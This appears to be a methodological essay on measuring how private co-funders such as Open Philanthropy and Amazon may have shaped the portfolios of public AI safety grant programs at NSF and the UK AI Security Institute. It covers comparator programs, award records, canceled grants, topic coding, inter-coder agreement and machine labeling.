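| DASS | April 2021, then January 2022 and 2023 | Up to $750,000 | US universities and nonprofits | Software that complies with the law |
| Alignment Project (co-funded) | September 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | AI that follows human intent and stays under control |
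| Systemic Safety Grants | November 2024 | Up to £200,000 | UK organizations, including companies | Society's resilience to AI |
| Challenge Fund | March to August 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and nonprofits worldwide | AI safety and security |

No pair matches on all six features.

### SLES and three NSF programs

NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* is the closest of the three in time to the SLES call. Its deadline was February 15, 2023, twelve days before NSF posted the SLES call, and its planned budget of $10 million equaled that of one SLES round. Formal methods use logic and mathematics to specify what a system should do and to prove that it does it. Each research project had to pair an expert in formal methods with an expert in another area of computing, and machine learning was one of five priority areas. A team that wanted to prove a neural network safe could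 plausibly have applied to either program.

However, the pairing rule required every FMitF research team to include a formal methods expert, so a comparison with FMitF can't show whether SLES funded unusually many of them. FMitF also planned ten grants of up to $100,000 for turning research prototypes into usable tools. SLES had nothing similar, so those grants should be left out of the comparison. In the next FMitF call, NSF raised the limit for research projects to $1 million, which brings later awards closer in size to those of SLES.

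NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* is a good match for the kind of researcher who won SLES grants, since many of them came from that field. NSF listed safety, verification and machine learning among the call's core research areas, and asked what verification could mean for autonomous systems that learn from experience. But a CPS project needs a physical component, which rules out most work on chatbots. NSF also accepted small and medium proposals at any time, so those awards have no rounds to compare with a SLES round, and anyone comparing the two programs would have to select CPS projects by start date.

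All of CPS's partners are public agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Transportation and NIH, so the program is solely publicly funded. NSF panels review every proposal, but the partners look for projects that serve their missions, such as protecting industrial control systems from attack or improving medical devices. The awards may therefore reflect the partners' preferences. Projects that NSF alone funded would be a cleaner comparison for SLES.

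RI is much broader. NSF describes it as covering AI, machine learning, computer vision, language technology and computational neuroscience, and does not require projects to deal with safety. It is one of ten programs in NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* call, which had a planned budget of $280 million for 400 to 600 awards. NSF gave no separate figure for RI. A researcher could compare SLES with only the RI projects that concern safety. However, if the researcher used the SLES call to decide what counts as safety, the selected projects would resemble SLES because of how they were picked.

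None of the three calls is a good match for the largest SLES projects. NSF planned up to five Foundation Projects and four Synergy Projects per round. If all nine received the maximum, the Synergy Projects would get $1.5 million each, or 60 percent of the $10 million total. Neither FMitF nor RI could fund a project that big. CPS could, but only in its top class, in which NSF expected to make one award.

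### FAI and DASS

*NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon (FAI)* and *Designing Accountable Software Systems (DASS)* are the best match in timing, budget and number of awards. The same two NSF directorates, one for computing and one for the social sciences, ran both programs, and the 2021 deadlines were less than four months apart. NSF planned to spend $7.6 million on 10 to 12 FAI awards and $7.5 million on 10 DASS awards.

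DASS and FAI differ more in subject than in budget. DASS funds research on software that has to comply with laws and regulations, such as European rules on personal data, whether or not the software involves AI. Every DASS team had to include someone with expertise in law or a social, behavioral or economic science, whereas FAI required a lead investigator with expertise in computer science and only encouraged input from other fields. If DASS turns out to have funded more legal scholars, these requirements could explain the difference without Amazon's preferences playing any part.

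A more serious problem is that each program affected the other's applicants. In the DASS call, NSF listed Fairness in AI (FAI) among the existing programs that applicants should consider, and encouraged them to choose whichever best fitted their work. Some fairness proposals that might have gone to DASS presumably went to FAI instead. The right baseline is what NSF would have funded if FAI, its program with Amazon, had never existed. Because DASS made its awards while FAI was available, using them as the baseline exaggerates the difference in topics.

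The 2021 DASS round is a better choice than the later ones. In the second DASS call, NSF defined accountability as responsibility for complying with law, regulation or public policy, which moved the program further from fairness in general.

SLES may have drawn proposals away from its comparators in the same way. NSF did not let teams submit substantially the same proposal to CPS or FMitF while another NSF program was considering it, so a team that submitted an idea to SLES could not also submit it to those programs at the same time.

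### The Alignment Project and AISI's own programs

AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* opened on October 15, 2024, closed on November 26, and offered grants for 12 months of work. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported the £4 million total at the launch, before anyone had won a grant, so that figure was a budget. The government had set aside £8.5 million for the whole scheme.

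This program's subject makes it a poor comparator for topics. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) answers for applicants, distinguishes systemic safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, from "model safety", which means making the models themselves safer. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks as examples of the risks. The Alignment Project is almost entirely about the models. The UK AI Security Institute wanted ways to design AI systems that do not attempt harmful actions, and ways to stop them if they do. Any difference in topics between the two portfolios would therefore largely reflect AISI's own definitions.

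The selection process differed too. AISI reserved the right to choose partly at random which systemic proposals advanced to the expert panel. If it did, some features of the portfolio are due to chance. AISI also wanted to fund groups it was barely aware of or had underestimated, so its winners could easily be less familiar than those of a program without that aim.

The Challenge Fund is much closer to the Alignment Project. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, and the Alignment Project covers two of those four. According to a notice from the AI Security Institute (2025), the fund closed on August 1, 2025, two days after the Alignment Project opened. AISI accepted foreign applicants to both and gave shortlisted teams similar help, though for four weeks in the Alignment Project instead of the usual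 two.

Companies could not apply to the Challenge Fund, and its grants were smaller than the Alignment Project's. Grants Online's *New £5 Million Fund for Research on AI Security* puts the total at £5 million, enough for 25 grants at the £200,000 maximum. A closer comparison would include only the Challenge Fund's control and alignment projects and the Alignment Project's grants of up to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits. But it would leave out the larger grants, which AISI could not have made under the Challenge Fund's rules.

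### Differences that come from the rules

Scope rules can make two portfolios differ even if reviewers with the same preferences choose both. NSF treated security as a core area of CPS, but SLES excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Suppose reviewers fund ten CPS projects, with two on attacks, four on verification and four on control. Under the SLES rules, they replace the two attack projects with one more on verification and one more on control. Verification now makes up 50 percent of the SLES portfolio but only 40 percent of the CPS portfolio, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that Open Philanthropy favors verification. If the analyst first removes the attack projects from CPS, verification makes up four of the remaining eight projects, which is also 50 percent.

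Other rules are harder to correct for. NSF required every SLES applicant to define "end-to-end" safety precisely for the project, covering the whole system and not only the part that learns. Applicants also had to name the conditions under which the system would be safe and plan a rigorous test. For a Synergy Project, the test had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

A control theorist who works with drones can meet these requirements more easily than someone who studies the inner workings of language models, because nobody has a precise definition of safe behavior for a language model. The requirements could explain why control theory and formal methods were so common among the grantees, even if neither NSF nor its partners preferred those fields. Research on language models was still eligible, because NSF explicitly included general-purpose learning systems that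 others adapt for many uses.

Eligibility rules affect awards most directly. Every SLES grant went to an American institution because NSF accepted no others, while the Alignment Project's first grantees came from eight countries. This difference is not evidence of Open Philanthropy's or OpenAI's international outlook. A foreign university could not lead a Systemic Safety project, and foreign partners could receive at most 30 percent of a grant.

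The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was evidently willing to fund companies on its own, since businesses could lead projects in the Systemic Safety Grants, which had no co-funder. The Challenge Fund looks like the exception. The Alignment Project's openness to companies is therefore weak evidence of its private funders' influence. Those funders clearly had some say in the matter, though, because AISI told companies that they would face additional terms set by the coalition's funders.

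### Whether to match the wording of the call

Removing security projects from CPS is right only if NSF would have excluded them from SLES anyway. If Open Philanthropy asked for the exclusion, the lack of security projects in SLES is part of its influence, and removing them from CPS hides that influence. The same is true of any rule that a partner helped to write, so the more closely a comparator matches the wording of the co-funded call, the more of the partner's influence the comparison hides.

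An agency runs separate programs for different purposes. If the comparison ignores the wording of the calls, every difference in remit will look like the partner's influence.

The definition of influence as W − A, a topic's share of the awards with the partner minus its share without, can make this more precise. Let C be the share that the agency would have funded alone, with the same total budget, but under the call as published. Then:

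W − A = (W − C) + (C − A)

C − A is the partner's influence through the wording of the call. W − C is its influence in other ways, such as attracting certain applicants by its name or scoring proposals.

In the earlier invented example, ten of 15 projects were about language models with the company involved, and seven would have been without it. Suppose the company had persuaded the agency to add a sentence welcoming such projects, and that this sentence alone would have raised the number from seven to nine. W is then about 67 percent, C is 60 percent and A is about 47 percent. A comparator with the same wording would show a difference of about seven percentage points and miss the other 13 points of the company's influence. If the analyst instead used the agency's robotics program, where 20 percent of projects involve language models, the difference would be about 47 points, but only 20 of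 those would come from the company's influence and the rest from the difference in subject between the two programs.

A matched comparator shows whether the partner's presence changed who applied and who won, given the call as published, while an unmatched one shows how the co-funded program's awards differ from what the agency pays for elsewhere. A legislator who wants to know what the partnership added to the agency's research may well prefer the unmatched comparison, but it does not estimate the partner's influence. Estimating all of W − A would require a comparator that resembles the call the agency would have written alone, and no draft of that call is available.

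The matched result can also be larger than the unmatched one, so the two can't be reported as a minimum and a maximum. For example, a company might insist on wording that discourages research on language models, while its name attracts people who do that research. These effects could cancel out in the unmatched comparison, but the matched comparison would still show a large influence.

### Which parts of the SLES call could be the partners' work

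SLES is a good test because NSF had recently published a similar call, FMitF, without private partners. In both calls, NSF asked for theories and methods that "go beyond specific problem instances" and described an ideal proposal partly by its potential for "lasting impact". Both also list Anindya Banerjee and Pavithra Prabhakar as program directors. NSF staff most likely adapted the FMitF text for SLES. Matching on the shared passages would not remove any of the partners' influence, because those passages predate SLES.

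The exclusion of security research also has a precedent. NSF had already ruled out FMitF projects that focused on particular vulnerabilities or attacks, although it allowed security as part of a broader effort to make systems correct. In the FAI call, it directed researchers working on differential privacy, a way of protecting individuals' data, to a separate program on secure computing. NSF seems to have regularly sent such work elsewhere, so the SLES exclusion was probably its own idea. However, the SLES exclusion is stricter than FMitF's, and the partners may have influenced that.

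Other passages have no obvious counterpart in the FMitF, CPS or RI material. These include the concern about systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, the interest in reverse-engineering trained models, and the rule against projects that improve safety mainly by improving accuracy. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, singled out the accuracy rule and read it as excluding research with "high capabilities externalities". This means work that makes AI more powerful as a side effect, which worries many people in that community. One commenter thought the rule was narrower and would still allow, for example, tools for understanding a model even if they helped developers improve its abilities more than its safety.

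The author also described the call as the result of "a year of negotiation". That would have given the partners plenty of time to influence the text, but the author didn't say who negotiated or about what. They may have spent the year negotiating over money or access to the reviews. The author called Open Philanthropy's support "essential to creating this opportunity", which fits the possibility that NSF would not have run SLES alone. But the author was thanking a donor, and people tend to give generous credit when they do that.

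A reasonable compromise is to match SLES only on the rules that have a precedent at NSF. The comparison group would then be non-security FMitF research projects that involve machine learning, whether or not they deal with unintended objectives or the insides of models. If SLES funded many more projects on those two subjects, one plausible reason would be the partners' influence on the wording of its call. Another would be timing, since NSF wrote the FMitF call in 2022 and its staff may have developed new interests by the following February.

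The dilemma applies to the coalition's original members, such as Anthropic, but not to a partner that joins after the call is published, as OpenAI apparently did with the Alignment Project. Matching on the call's wording can't hide a later partner's influence.

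## What award records and abstracts can and cannot show

After choosing a comparator, a researcher has to collect both sets of awards. For American programs, the main source is NSF Award Search, a public database with a record for each grant. Universities often publish copies of these records. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* covers Augusta's part of a SLES project shared with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. The two teams want to check whether a machine with several learning components, such as a self-driving car, will avoid accidents in unfamiliar surroundings.

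| Field | Augusta's entry | Use in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Begins "Collaborative Research: SLES:" | Identifies the program and signals that another institution has its own grant |
| Abstract | One long paragraph on aims, outreach and methods | Main evidence of the topic |
| Dates | December 1, 2023 to November 30, 2026 | Place the grant in a funding round |
| Amount | $270,913 | Augusta's funding, not the whole project's |
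| Funder | National Science Foundation | Gives no separate figure for the partners |

NSF's own records have more fields. The record for *Investigating Innovative Strategies for Effective Teamwork in Engineering*, an education award to Nebraska, also lists an award number, a lead researcher, programs, and two amounts (the estimated total and the funds NSF has obligated, or committed, so far). Both amounts are $333,551 because this is a standard grant. With a continuing grant, NSF adds money in increments, so the obligated amount can stay below the total for years. NSF planned to make all SLES awards as standard grants, but if the comparison group includes continuing grants, the estimated total is the fairer figure.

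### Finding the co-funded awards

NSF told SLES applicants that their titles "should" begin with "SLES:", which makes most of the awards easy to find. But a search for titles that start with those letters would miss Augusta's grant and Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, because both titles start with "Collaborative Research". Searching for "SLES" anywhere in the title works better.

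Program labels are another way to sort awards, but one award can have several. Nebraska's education award has four, including one for a program that helps states with little federal research funding. That label reflects the university's location rather than the project's subject. An award might also carry the labels of both SLES and a comparison program, and a careless search would then count it in both groups.

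Abstracts sometimes name the co-funder. A sentence near the end of Augusta's abstract credits a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy but omits Good Ventures. CPS-VO's copy of Georgia Tech's second-round record has no such sentence, even though its title includes "SLES". Anyone who used the sentence to separate co-funded awards from solely public ones would therefore misclassify Georgia Tech's. Two records are too few to tell whether NSF dropped the sentence in the second round or used it inconsistently.

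Published papers can help to find awards that these searches miss. The acknowledgment that NSF suggests to SLES grantees includes the grant number.

### Counting projects rather than records

A SLES project can have several records, as ReDDDoT projects do, because institutions that apply together can receive separate grants. NSF's announcement of the 11 first-round SLES projects lists 18 institutions, counting a university once for each project it belongs to, so the projects could have up to 18 records. The table uses that maximum to illustrate how much it matters whether one counts projects or records.

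| First round of SLES | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | 18 | 11 |
| Average amount | $610,000 | $990,000 |
| Entries from multi-institution projects | 13 (72 percent) | 6 (55 percent) |
| Titles that mention reinforcement learning | 5 (28 percent) | 3 (27 percent) |

Without merging records that belong to the same project, the average SLES project would look almost 40 percent smaller than it is. Merging barely changes the share of projects on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, but that is partly luck. If one topic attracted most of the large teams, counting records instead of projects would exaggerate its share.

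The actual number of records may be lower than 18, because a lead university can receive the whole grant and pay its partners from it. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, lists the project that Illinois shares with South Carolina under a title without "Collaborative Research." If that project has only one record, South Carolina won't appear as a recipient even though one of its professors is on the team.

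Records of the same project can have slightly different titles. Arizona State's title has an extra hyphen and lacks an "and" that appears in NSF's announcement. Removing prefixes and punctuation, comparing what is left, and then checking the abstracts is therefore safer than matching titles exactly. FindGrants, a website for grant seekers, has an entry with the same abstract as Augusta's but an amount of up to $400,000 and an end date of July 31, 2027, eight months after Augusta's. The entry could be for Nebraska's part of the project, or for a replacement grant to a researcher who changed universities, in which case adding up all the amounts might count some money twice. The text is enough to identify the project, but calculating its total budget requires the award numbers and recipients.

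Merging also prevents mistakes about project size. Arizona State's $750,000 grant is below the $800,000 limit for a Foundation Project, but it lasts four years and Foundation Projects could last only three, so it must be part of a larger Synergy Project. University news pages sometimes state the category, as the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab did for a Synergy proposal involving Dinesh Jayaraman.

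### Amazon's missing share

Comparisons by money are especially unreliable for FAI. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the budgets in its award list include only the NSF-funded portion. If Amazon paid a fraction a of a project, then:

total budget = recorded budget / (1 − a)

Suppose an FAI project cost $1 million and Amazon paid 40 percent. NSF's list would show only the remaining $600,000. A project in DASS, the comparison program, with the maximum budget of $750,000 would look 25 percent bigger than the FAI project, even though the FAI project was a third bigger.

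The call's budget limits can narrow down the missing amount. The 2021 call required FAI projects to cost between $600,000 and $1 million. If NSF's list shows $450,000 for a project at a single university, Amazon must have paid between $150,000 and $550,000, or 25 to 55 percent of the total. This works only after merging the records of joint projects, because a low figure could otherwise be one university's share.

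SLES probably doesn't have this problem. Open Philanthropy gave its money to NSF to pass on, so the recorded grants should include the partners' contribution. The University of New Hampshire's $1,499,417 award supports this. If that figure left out a quarter of the budget, the project would have cost about $2 million, well over the $1.5 million limit.

FAI award amounts exclude private money and SLES amounts include it, so the two programs' budgets shouldn't be added together. Counting projects avoids the problem. Within FAI, each topic's share of the money would still be correct if Amazon paid the same fraction of every project, but applicants learned the split only after winning, so it may have varied.

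### Lists without abstracts

British records are less detailed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the leaders, organizations and titles of the 20 Systemic Safety projects, but not their abstracts or individual amounts. Some titles are clear, such as one on AI agents in judicial decisions, but an outsider can learn very little from "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". AISI also describes seven areas that the projects cover, including workers' safety and disinformation, but does not assign each project to an area. Nor does the list show how partners divide the money when they share a project, as King's College London does with two companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics.

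In its February 2026 announcement for the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute linked to a full list of awardees, described three of the 60 projects, and gave no individual amounts. In one, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another, economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

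Grantees' universities have described other projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, and a study of the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a project on trust and misalignment between people and AI, led by the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak.

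Economists lead two of these six projects, but we can't infer their share of the portfolio from this sample. AISI picked three of the projects to show the program's range, and the other three are here because their departments publicized them. A proper comparison has to start from the full list and should use the same kind of text for both programs. If a researcher read long descriptions of Alignment Project awards but only the titles of Systemic Safety awards, the Alignment Project would seem to cover more topics per project just because its text was longer.

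### What an abstract is evidence of

At least part of an award abstract is written after the funding decision. The Augusta and Georgia Tech abstracts end with the same sentence, which states that the project passed NSF's review, so an applicant could not have written it in the proposal. The rest of an abstract may also differ from what the reviewers read.

Much of an abstract has little to do with the research topic. Augusta's begins with the general dangers of autonomous systems, then lists planned courses, school visits and mentoring. NSF's broader impacts criterion makes passages like these common. The distinctive part of the project comes only after them: a new formal language for stating safety requirements under uncertainty, methods to check neural networks against those requirements, and tests on small autonomous cars.

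Georgia Tech's abstract shows how closely an applicant can follow a call. NSF's call has a 31-word sentence about why testing a system on a fixed set of data gives limited assurance, and the abstract repeats it with one word changed, from "high-stakes" to "complex". The call's phrase "anomalous and unsafe behavior" appears four times in the abstract. The abstract's most specific detail is that the team will combine control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods.

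Two teams that borrowed this much from the call could write very similar abstracts but do quite different research. Conversely, an SLES project and a CPS project on the same problem may look unrelated if each team repeats its own program's call. Word overlap would then partly reflect the wording of the calls. Removing the standard sentences and the passages copied from each call before sorting the abstracts by topic would reduce this error.

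*Science of Safe AI*, the SLES grantees' report, describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and medical advice than for robots, with a meaning that depends on the context. The word "safety" may therefore mean different things in two abstracts.

One way to check an abstract is to compare it with the team's later work. NSF's summary of a project at the University of Wisconsin-Madison describes algorithms that detect data unlike what a system normally encounters. Li and Zhu's (2025) slides for the grantees' meeting, *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, start with a driving system that mistakes an unknown object for a billboard with 95 percent confidence, then turn to language models that can also handle images. Someone reading only NSF's summary would probably not count this as a language model project.

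Papers that cite the grant number allow a broader check, although researchers often credit several grants in one paper. NSF also requires a public project outcomes report within 120 days of a grant's end and posts it exactly as the lead researcher submits it. Augusta's report should be due by the end of March 2027 and Arizona State's in January 2028, if neither grant gets an extension. For most SLES projects, papers and talks are the best check available for now.

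When the question is how a partner affected selection, later papers are most useful for clarifying a vague abstract and shouldn't simply replace it. Reviewers in 2023 chose a proposal, and the team may have moved toward language models afterward because the whole field did. A change of subject after the award belongs in a separate column.

### Grants that NSF later canceled

In 2025, NSF began canceling existing grants. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) reports that the cuts targeted research on diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation. By May 21, NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. The education directorate lost 839 of them, and AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that the social sciences directorate lost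 nearly 300.

These totals are for directorates, not programs, so they don't show whether FAI or its comparators lost awards. FAI was probably more exposed to losses than SLES, because it dealt with social bias and the social sciences directorate helped run it, as it did DASS. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who lost a grant to study how AI could reduce bias in medical information. That subject would have suited FAI, but the article doesn't name the program.

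SLES belonged only to the computing directorate, but some of the universities it funded were targeted. AERA attributes nearly 200 of the terminations to a general cancellation of Harvard's grants, and Harvard has one first-round SLES project. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, which shares two other first-round SLES projects. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks canceled research grants, found that those 18 grants covered a wide range of topics. These sources do not establish that any SLES grant was terminated or suspended.

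Officials may have cancelled some grants because of the wording of their abstracts. Miller and Zimmer report in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards* that Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder suspected she had lost a grant on AI literacy because of a single word. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a retina study that lost $490,000. The reason is unclear, but the grant mentioned the "diversity" of immune cells. If officials did choose grants by their wording, an analysis of the surviving abstracts would underrepresent the topics that used those words. The rule can't have been that simple, though, because Augusta's abstract promises to promote diversity and the university lists its grant as active.

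To reconstruct the original portfolio, a researcher can start with NSF's announcements from the time of the awards and look up each grant in both NSF's termination list and Grant Witness's database. Checking both matters because Grant Witness reports that NSF has not updated its list since June 2025 and that suspensions are missing from public records, while Grant Witness's database relies partly on submissions from affected researchers. Physics Today also notes that the counts may include reinstated grants. The work is manageable. For George Washington University's *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*, a student team linked terminations to other grant data for 2018 to 2025. Canceled grants should stay in the portfolio because the public body selected them, and any influence a co-funder had on selection came before the cancellation.

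### Proposals that lost

With enough time, a researcher can merge duplicate records, ask NSF for the missing budgets and trace canceled grants. Declined proposals are much harder to get, and they are the most important gap because without them we can't see what the reviewers had to choose from.

Suppose a program receives 100 proposals and funds 20, of which ten are about language models. If 50 of the proposals were about language models, they had the same 20 percent chance as the rest, and the reviewers showed no preference for the topic. If only 20 were, half of them won, compared with 12.5 percent of the others. The award list is identical in both cases. Let q be the topic's share of proposals and W its share of awards. The topic's success rate relative to all other topics is then:

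relative success rate = W(1 − q) / (q(1 − W))

In the example, the relative success rate is 1 when q is 50 percent and 4 when q is 20 percent. Only W is public. A co-funder that attracted applicants through its name or the wording of the call would mostly change q, while one that affected the scoring would change the relative success rate. Without q, a researcher can't tell these two effects apart, however good the abstracts are.

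Award lists contain no information about applicants who were rejected, whether before or after shortlisting. AISI turned down more than 740 applications to the Alignment Project and more than 280 to the Systemic Safety Grants. It made most of its selection for the Alignment Project when shortlisting, whereas it rejected about three-quarters of the Systemic Safety applications that had been shortlisted.

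NSF treats reviews as confidential and sends them to applicants without the reviewers' names. Open Philanthropy has had access to the SLES proposals and reviews, so it has been better placed than the public to study how the program chose. Applicants can publish their rejected proposals, but the few who do are unlikely to be typical. Even a count of declined proposals by topic, without names or text, would be enough to calculate q.

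## Comparing research topics

After merging the records, a researcher sorts the projects into subject categories by fixed rules, so that similar projects get the same treatment whoever funded them. This is called topic coding. Some projects could fit more than one category. The University of Virginia's SLES project, for example, uses reinforcement learning to find rare situations in which self-driving software fails. One reader would file it under transport, and another under advanced AI because AI companies also train chatbots with reinforcement learning. Anyone who settles such cases one at a time, knowing that Open Philanthropy helped to pay, can easily end up with the answer they expected.

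### Writing a codebook

The rules go into a codebook, which contains a definition of each category, an example or two, and instructions for borderline cases. A codebook for SLES might have a category called "control and physical systems", for projects on control theory, robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. The instructions might exclude a project whose summary mentions robots only as a possible application.

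The same codebook has to work for both portfolios, so borrowing one from a funder is risky. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a copy of the call, lists research areas ranging from information theory and cryptography to benchmark design and post-training. That list would sort the Alignment Project's awards quite well, but most of the Systemic Safety Grants, such as the one on AI in high-hazard workplaces, would go under "other". The comparison would then mostly reflect the differences between AISI's two calls.

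Coders should test the draft categories on abstracts that they won't use in the comparison, revise any categories they disagree about, and then stop making changes. If they keep adjusting categories after seeing each funder's counts, they can produce almost any result.

Many projects need more than one topic code. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research center in Tübingen, Germany, won an Alignment Project grant to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. The institute says the project will advance six of the program's research areas. Counting it once in each area would give it six times the weight of a project with a single code. An analyst could instead count it as a sixth of a project in each area, or choose one main code, record the others separately, and check whether including them changes the result. The counts below use main codes.

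Coders also shouldn't know which program funded each award. Someone who isn't coding can strip the abstracts of program names, acknowledgments of partners, and passages copied from the calls, then shuffle the two sets together. This won't always work, because a coder who has read the SLES call may still recognize an applicant's references to "end-to-end" safety.

### Measuring agreement

Two people then code every project without consulting each other. The share of projects on which they agree makes them look better than they are, because two people guessing would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

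κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of projects on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two coders read 20 abstracts and decide whether each is about language models. Both answer yes for nine and no for seven. The first coder alone answers yes for three, and the second alone for one. They agree on 16 of 20, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.8. The first coder answered yes 60 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, so by chance they would both answer yes 30 percent of the time and both answer no 20 percent of the time. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. That is respectable, but the remaining disagreement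 could move a few projects between categories, which would matter a great deal in a portfolio of 11.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most projects, if nearly every project belongs in the same category. Suppose two coders are asked whether each of 20 Alignment Project awards concerns alignment. Both answer yes for 18, and they split on the other two, each answering no once. They agree 90 percent of the time, yet kappa is about −0.05, because two people who each answer yes 95 percent of the time would agree on 90.5 percent of awards by chance. Raw agreement is therefore worth reporting next to kappa for each category. Both figures should be calculated from the codes assigned before the coders met to settle their disagreements.

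### Coding by machine

Two people can sort the 11 first-round SLES awards by topic in an afternoon. NSF's Robust Intelligence program (RI), a possible comparison, is part of a call with 400 to 600 planned awards, and sorting that many makes software attractive.

The older method is a topic model. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and each document as a mixture of topics. The analyst chooses how many topics to look for, the software finds the groups of words, and the analyst names them. The analyst doesn't have to write a codebook, but also can't control what the topics are about. If enough abstracts discuss outreach at length, as Augusta University's does, the software may well produce an outreach topic. It may also build a topic from phrases that applicants copied from the SLES call, which would separate SLES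 from the Cyber-Physical Systems program (CPS) even if the research were identical. NSF's press summaries, at one to three sentences each, are too short for a topic model.

A language model can apply a written codebook to each abstract, which solves the problem of uncontrolled topics, but its errors are more systematic than a tired human's. A model that classifies every abstract mentioning generative AI as a generative AI project will repeat that mistake hundreds of times, and the errors won't cancel out. It may also recognize a well-known project, and therefore its funder, even with the program's name removed.

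*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) had 18 models redo 37 labeling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about a third of the conclusions were wrong. Models have improved a lot, so the rate is probably lower now, but an analyst can still try several models and prompts and keep the combination that gives the most interesting result.

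Classification errors distort the comparison most when they are more common in one portfolio than in the other. Suppose 20 percent of awards in both a co-funded and a public program are about language models. The co-funded call mentioned generative AI, so many applicants did too, and the classifier wrongly labels 15 percent of the remaining co-funded projects as language model research, compared with 5 percent of the remaining public ones. It would then put the language model share at 32 percent for the co-funded program and 24 percent for the public one, even though the true shares are equal.

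Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They found that machine labels could cause substantial bias even when 80 to 90 percent of them were correct. Their solution, design-based supervised learning, combines the machine's labels with a random sample that people have coded by hand:

corrected label = machine label + (R / π) × (hand label − machine label)

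A project's label is 1 if the project is about language models and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the project is in the hand-coded sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that a project is in the sample.

In the example, the machine labels 64 of the 200 co-funded projects as language model research. People then code a random 50, so π is a quarter, and find six false labels and no missed projects. Each error counts four times, because it stands for about four in the whole portfolio. Subtracting 24 from 64 leaves 40 projects, or 20 percent of the portfolio, which is the correct share. A real sample would rarely give the exact share, but the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the machine is. Poor labels only make it less precise. The method assumes that the hand codes are correct, so it depends on a good codebook and on coders who agree.

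### Distance between two portfolios

With topic shares for both portfolios, a single number can express how far apart they are. One of the simplest is the total variation distance:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p_j − q_j|

The sum runs over all categories j, and p_j and q_j are the shares of category j in portfolios P and Q. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the portfolios have no category in common. Suppose one portfolio is 40 percent language models and 60 percent robots, and the other is 70 percent language models and 30 percent robots. D is then 0.3, which means that 30 percent of the projects in one portfolio would have to change category for the two to match.

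Two small portfolios will differ somewhat by chance, and a permutation test estimates how much. The test pools every project's topic, randomly splits them into two groups the same sizes as the original portfolios, and calculates D for those groups. This is repeated 10,000 times. If the groups are at least as far apart as the real portfolios in only 200 of the splits, the p-value is 0.02. Chance is then an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the test can't show whether a partner's influence or a difference between the calls caused it.

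### The first round of SLES

NSF's summaries give enough detail to code all 11 first-round SLES projects into three broad categories. A single coder who knew the projects' funder assigned these codes to illustrate the method, so a proper study would have to redo them. The table identifies each project by the first university NSF lists.

| University | Subject | Main code | Reinforcement learning in title |
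|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin-Madison | Detecting unfamiliar data | Other machine learning | No |
| Princeton | Supervising robots and self-driving cars | Control and physical systems | No |
| Virginia Tech | Power systems | Control and physical systems | No |
| Michigan | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning | Control and physical systems | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning for robots | Control and physical systems | Yes |
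| Harvard | Theory of generative AI safety | Generative models | No |
| Illinois | Autonomous systems and unexpected changes | Control and physical systems | No |
| Pennsylvania, with Berkeley | Safe learning in unknown environments | Control and physical systems | No |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Control and physical systems | Yes |
| Nebraska-Lincoln | Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Control and physical systems | No |
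| UCLA | Safety constraints on sequence generation | Generative models | No |

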